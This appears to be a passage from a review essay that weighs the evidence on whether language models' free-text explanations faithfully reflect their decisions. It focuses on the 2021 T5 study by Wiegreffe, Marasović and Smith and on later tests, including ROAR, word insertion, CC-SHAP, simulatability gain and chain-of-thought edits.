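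Their results also support using gradients on sentence pairs like those in E-SNLI, although Hooker and colleagues had found plain gradients to be no better than random on images. They scored attributions on SNLI, the dataset to which E-SNLI adds explanations. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means that masking the top-ranked words destroys performance immediately. Gradient attributions scored 50.7 for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, averaged over five training runs, but only 18.7 for an older type of network. A variant that multiplies gradients by the input scored 41.0 for RoBERTa and −10.7 for the older network. Results from one model don't carry over to another, so Wiegreffe and colleagues were right to run a reliability check on T5 itself.

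*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores and recommends more caution in using them to compare methods. It's unclear how much this bias matters for T5, because blurriness is easier to picture in a map of image pixels than in a ranking of 14 or 20 words.

ROAR still gives better evidence than the overlap figures. It tests whether the rankings have any practical effect, and it can detect a link that runs through the written label, which the gradients can't. But Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith adopted it after T5 had done badly on the original test, so it needed stronger controls than these experiments had.

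### The correction of August 2022

In August 2022, Wiegreffe and colleagues corrected the published paper after Aaron Chan pointed out a problem with their use of the term "simulatability". They had applied it to a score that uses the gold label instead of the model's own answer, and they now call what that score measures "rationale quality".

The corrected paper still concludes that T5 passes both tests. In a new discussion of the metric, the authors suggest developing a form of simulatability that separates bad rationales from wrong labels and still works when a model's output is noisy. In the crossed test, such a score could show whether a model writes worse explanations after masking or equally good explanations for the wrong answers.

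## Evidence from later tests of model explanations

### Readings of the 2021 result

In *Research Statement*, written around 2024 to summarize past work, Wiegreffe later described the T5 result in stronger terms than the experiments support, crediting the paper with "showing high parameter sharing between prediction and explanation". The noise test compared a model's outputs and the masking test compared retrained models, so neither measured parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

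In one sense the claim is true by design, since I→OR uses the same parameters to write its label and its rationale. Faithfulness depends on whether the parts of T5 that lead it to answer "have fun" also shape its sentence about having fun. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith could have tested this by disabling parts of the network and checking whether labels and rationales change together, but they didn't.

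Wiegreffe was more cautious in the 2022 dissertation, citing the same paper for the view that free-text explanations are "not easily produced in a faithful manner" by the network that chooses the label. In the dissertation's attributions for the hamburger question, the answer choice "have fun" matters a lot for the label, while the rationale depends more evenly on the whole question, with peaks at words such as "trying". So T5 passed the masking test on a dataset where, in at least one case, its label and rationale depended on different words.

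Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) were more skeptical. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, they found it surprising that T5 passed. They suggest that the similarity thresholds may have been too loose and that the result may depend on untested design choices. Both criticisms seem fair, especially for the masking test, which had no fixed threshold.

Parcalabescu and Frank also raise a more basic objection, which applies to nearly every test that changes a model's input and checks whether its answers and explanations still fit together. They argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because consistent outputs can come from unrelated internal processes. The pathways for answering and explaining "may not even share parameters", and a model that does share them could still contradict itself. They accept that self-consistency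 is necessary for faithfulness, which is about as much as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith claimed for their 2021 tests. Their objection is a bigger problem for the later claim about parameter sharing.

### Inserting a word that changes the label

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tested T5-Base on E-SNLI and CoS-E by looking for words or short phrases that changed the model's label when inserted into the input. They counted the explanation for the new label as unfaithful if it didn't mention the inserted text.

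In one E-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." T5 answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changes T5's answer to "contradiction", but its explanation is still about height: "A man is not a tall person."

The explanation changed with the label and argues (badly) for the new one, so the two are clearly linked. But it leaves out the word that changed the label, and an association test can't detect that omission.

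One of their designs trains a single T5 to do both jobs and gives it the predicted label when it explains, which makes it the closest to I→OR. Its results, in percentages, were:

| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Of those, explanation omitted the insertion | Unfaithful cases among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 63.84 | 48.63 | 31.05 |
| CoS-E | 56.81 | 85.58 | 48.62 |

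These figures don't estimate how often T5's explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use, because Atanasova and colleagues tried several positions and candidate words for each input. Some of the words came from a trained editing model, and others were random adjectives and adverbs. More attempts would have found more failures. An insertion can also make a model attend to other words already in the input, and an explanation that mentions those words might then be right. The researchers assume this is rare but didn't test it. They checked for paraphrases and found none in the first 100 examples for each model.

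The researchers also turned T5's explanations into new inputs. For an example about a crowd talking outside a building, T5 had produced the label "neutral" and the explanation that people talking doesn't mean they are having a chat. When the researchers then gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, T5 predicted that the first implies the second, contradicting its explanation. This happened for 7.8% of E-SNLI inputs with the design closest to I→OR, although the method could build new pairs for only about 45% of them.

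Generating the explanation before the label didn't help. A design that did this with two separate models had unfaithful cases on 35.63% of E-SNLI inputs and 59.04% of CoS-E inputs. The second model also received the original input, so the design isn't quite the pipeline that Wiegreffe and colleagues criticized, but the result gives no reason to prefer pipelines.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

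In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models write the edits themselves. A model first labels a text, then makes a small edit that should change the label, and then labels the edited text. The faithfulness score is the share of edits that change the label.

They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and E-SNLI. The score rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Going from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters takes six doublings, or 72 points, so the trend can't continue far beyond the models they tested.

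It's less clear that larger models have more information about their own decisions. A model can turn a negative review positive by replacing "terrible" with "wonderful", based on what it has learned about positive reviews. A larger model would be better at writing the edit and labelling the result, so the score would rise even if the model had no information about how it made its original decision. Comparing its edits with another model's would help separate these skills from information about its own decisions.

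Kalyvas and colleagues' most useful finding for free-text rationales is that telling models to identify the key reasons for their label before editing made the explanations look more human but fit the models' behavior less well. The edits were smaller and matched human-marked evidence better, but they changed the label less often.

### Attributions in larger models

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a test much like the original overlap test from October 2020. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. In place of gradients, it uses Shapley values, which come from removing words:

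contribution of a word = average of (output with the word − output without it)

The average runs over different combinations of the other words, and the output is the probability of the text the model wrote. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they sample some.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks. The tests gave different results for the same models and data, though CC-SHAP agreed most with the word-insertion test. This disagreement weakens any conclusion drawn from passing a single test, including each of the two that T5 passed in Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's study.

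Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* that CC-SHAP takes more than four minutes per example. They used two faster attribution methods to study 428,000 explanations from two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. LIME hides parts of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Layer Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

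Their results, like the T5 results, depend on which measure they use to compare the two lists of attributions. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the commonsense questions in ECQA, integrated gradients give an average cosine similarity of 0.017 but an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.417. The March 2021 draft had the opposite pattern, with a high cosine similarity and a rank correlation near zero.

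For example, suppose three words have attributions of 1, 2 and 3 for the answer and −4, −1 and 2 for the explanation. Both lists rank the words in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But the products of each word's two attributions add up to −4 − 2 + 6 = 0, so the cosine is 0.

Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation because it varies more among five explanations of the same answer. With LIME on ECQA, the average score is 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. But this variation may reflect random noise. When they ranked the five explanations with LIME and again with integrated gradients, the two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Picking at random would give the same figures.

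The same difficulty affects T5. In the dissertation, Wiegreffe compares plain gradients with gradients multiplied by the input on CoS-E v1.0. On average, the two methods share 17% of the words in their top 10%, 24% in their top 20% and 31% in their top 30%. If those figures give the fraction of one list that also appears in the other, random lists would share 10%, 20% and 30%. Two closely related methods, applied to the same model and label, barely agree on which words matter, so it would be unwise to read much into whether a label and a rationale agree.

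Admoni and colleagues also trained models to favor explanations whose attributions matched those of the answer. On ECQA, the larger model's average Spearman score with LIME rose from 0.182 to 0.206. The gains mostly disappeared under a different attribution method. Cosine similarity also improved, though the models weren't trained for it, and the researchers argue from this that the models weren't exploiting quirks of LIME. But both scores came from the same LIME attributions, so the models could still have been exploiting those quirks.

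### Predicting what a model will do next

A faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Another model then predicts the first model's decision for a patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

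Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

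Like the leakage-adjusted score from Hase and colleagues, this score doesn't penalize an honest explanation of a mistake. The predictor also sees the model's original answer in both conditions, so repeating that answer in the explanation doesn't raise the score.

An explanation could help by stating what any sensible model would do. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The average gain for GPT-5 models fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 models from 35.0% to 33.2%. Across five families, 88% to 95% of the gain remained. The remaining 5% to 12% is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

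Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. As with the blue suit, the explanation supported the answer but left out a detail that affected it, in this case the victims' sex.

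The positive average is compatible with the failures because explanations can be informative most of the time and still hide what matters in a particular case. Someone relying on a single explanation cannot easily tell whether it is informative or hides something important.

The studies disagree more about the effect of model size. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models improved steadily with size and Gemma 3 models tended to improve, but proprietary models showed no clear trend. Parcalabescu and Frank could neither find nor rule out a relationship. Kalyvas and colleagues report a large effect, but it may come from their task, which also rewards skill at editing. These results don't establish how a model of T5-Base's size would compare, because T5 learned to explain by imitating thousands of human examples, while the newer models mostly explain when prompted.

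### Explaining before or after the answer

I→OR writes its label before its explanation, so the explanation can be faithful only if it describes how the model already chose the label. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, often called a chain of thought, and this text can affect the answer. Explanations written after the answer need different tests from reasoning written before it. Mayne and colleagues randomized the order, so their main result doesn't distinguish between the two.

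Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, directly compared explanations written after a model's answer with reasoning written before it. They gave 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini then tried to predict each model's answer to the second question, with or without the model's explanation for the first. Explanations written after the answer increased exact matches by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while reasoning written before it increased them by 18.4 to 24.0 points.

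Much of this large difference may come from what the reasoning reveals about the passage. In one example, the reasoning notes that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asks when that office was founded, so the reasoning practically gives the predictor the answer. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself.

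The weak result for explanations written afterward is more relevant to T5. Even a fixed template identifying the sentence in the passage that an attribution method ranked most influential did better, with gains of 9.9 to 16.9 points.

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers can also edit the reasoning. As Parcalabescu and Frank describe, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. But a model that can answer an easy question without reasoning will also ignore an inserted mistake, so the test provides little evidence about questions where reasoning is necessary.

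Turpin and colleagues (2023) instead added a hint, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the model's choice. Researchers at Anthropic used hidden hints in a similar way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Mayne and colleagues point out that such hints change newer models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

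Tutek and colleagues (2025), including Marasović, trained a model to unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. This comes closer to testing the model's parameters than anything in the 2021 paper, though it concerns reasoning that comes before an answer. A version for I→OR would have to target whatever produced the label and check the effect on the rationale.

### Testing the measures themselves

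All these results depend on the measures behind them. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested several measures of how well a rationale fits a label, including one based on the 2021 rationale quality score. (Aaron Chan, the first author, is also the person who prompted the correction to the 2021 paper.)

In one test, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith used the model's predicted label as its own rationale. This rationale matches the label exactly, so a good measure should score it highly. On E-SNLI, it scored −1.70 on a version of the quality score, with a standard deviation of 8.25 over three runs. It scored 54.77 on their own measure, which uses helper models trained from scratch to predict the task model's labels.

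Chan and colleagues also compared questions the model had answered correctly with questions it had got wrong. The rationale was always the label itself, so the scores for the two groups should have been about equal. The quality score differed by 20.18 points on E-SNLI and 27.56 on CoS-E v1.0, and the new measure differed by 1.85 and 5.37. Chan and colleagues score the helpers against the model's own label instead of the gold label, so these figures don't transfer exactly to the 2021 experiments. They still support the worry that falling accuracy can move the quality curves in both T5 tests even when the rationales fit their labels equally well.

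The quality score was more sensitive to changes in meaning than the researchers' own measure. When they altered the rationale so that it no longer matched the label, the quality score changed by 83.09 points on CoS-E v1.0, compared with 26.21 for their measure.

Some researchers would not accept Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's first test. Chan and colleagues think a bare label should score highest, while Jiang and colleagues designed RORA so that bare answers score low. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. Chan and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers need to look beyond this kind of fit.

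Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to words selected from the input. Sufficiency is higher when those words alone preserve the model's confidence, and comprehensiveness is higher when removing them lowers it.

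Suppose a model is 95% confident that the review "Not bad, and great fun" is positive. Its confidence might be 90% given only the word "great" and 85% given the review without "great". It might be 50% given only "not" and 40% given the review without "not". Sufficiency then favors "great" as the explanation and comprehensiveness favors "not", even though the model is the same and neither criterion is mistaken.

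Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right criterion depends on an explanation's claims about the model and how people will use the explanation. Their proof covers only attributions and selected words, and their framework excludes tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR. Choosing a criterion is harder for free-text rationales, because their claims are often vague. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" could mean that the model would have answered differently without the friends, or only that the friends were enough to support its answer.
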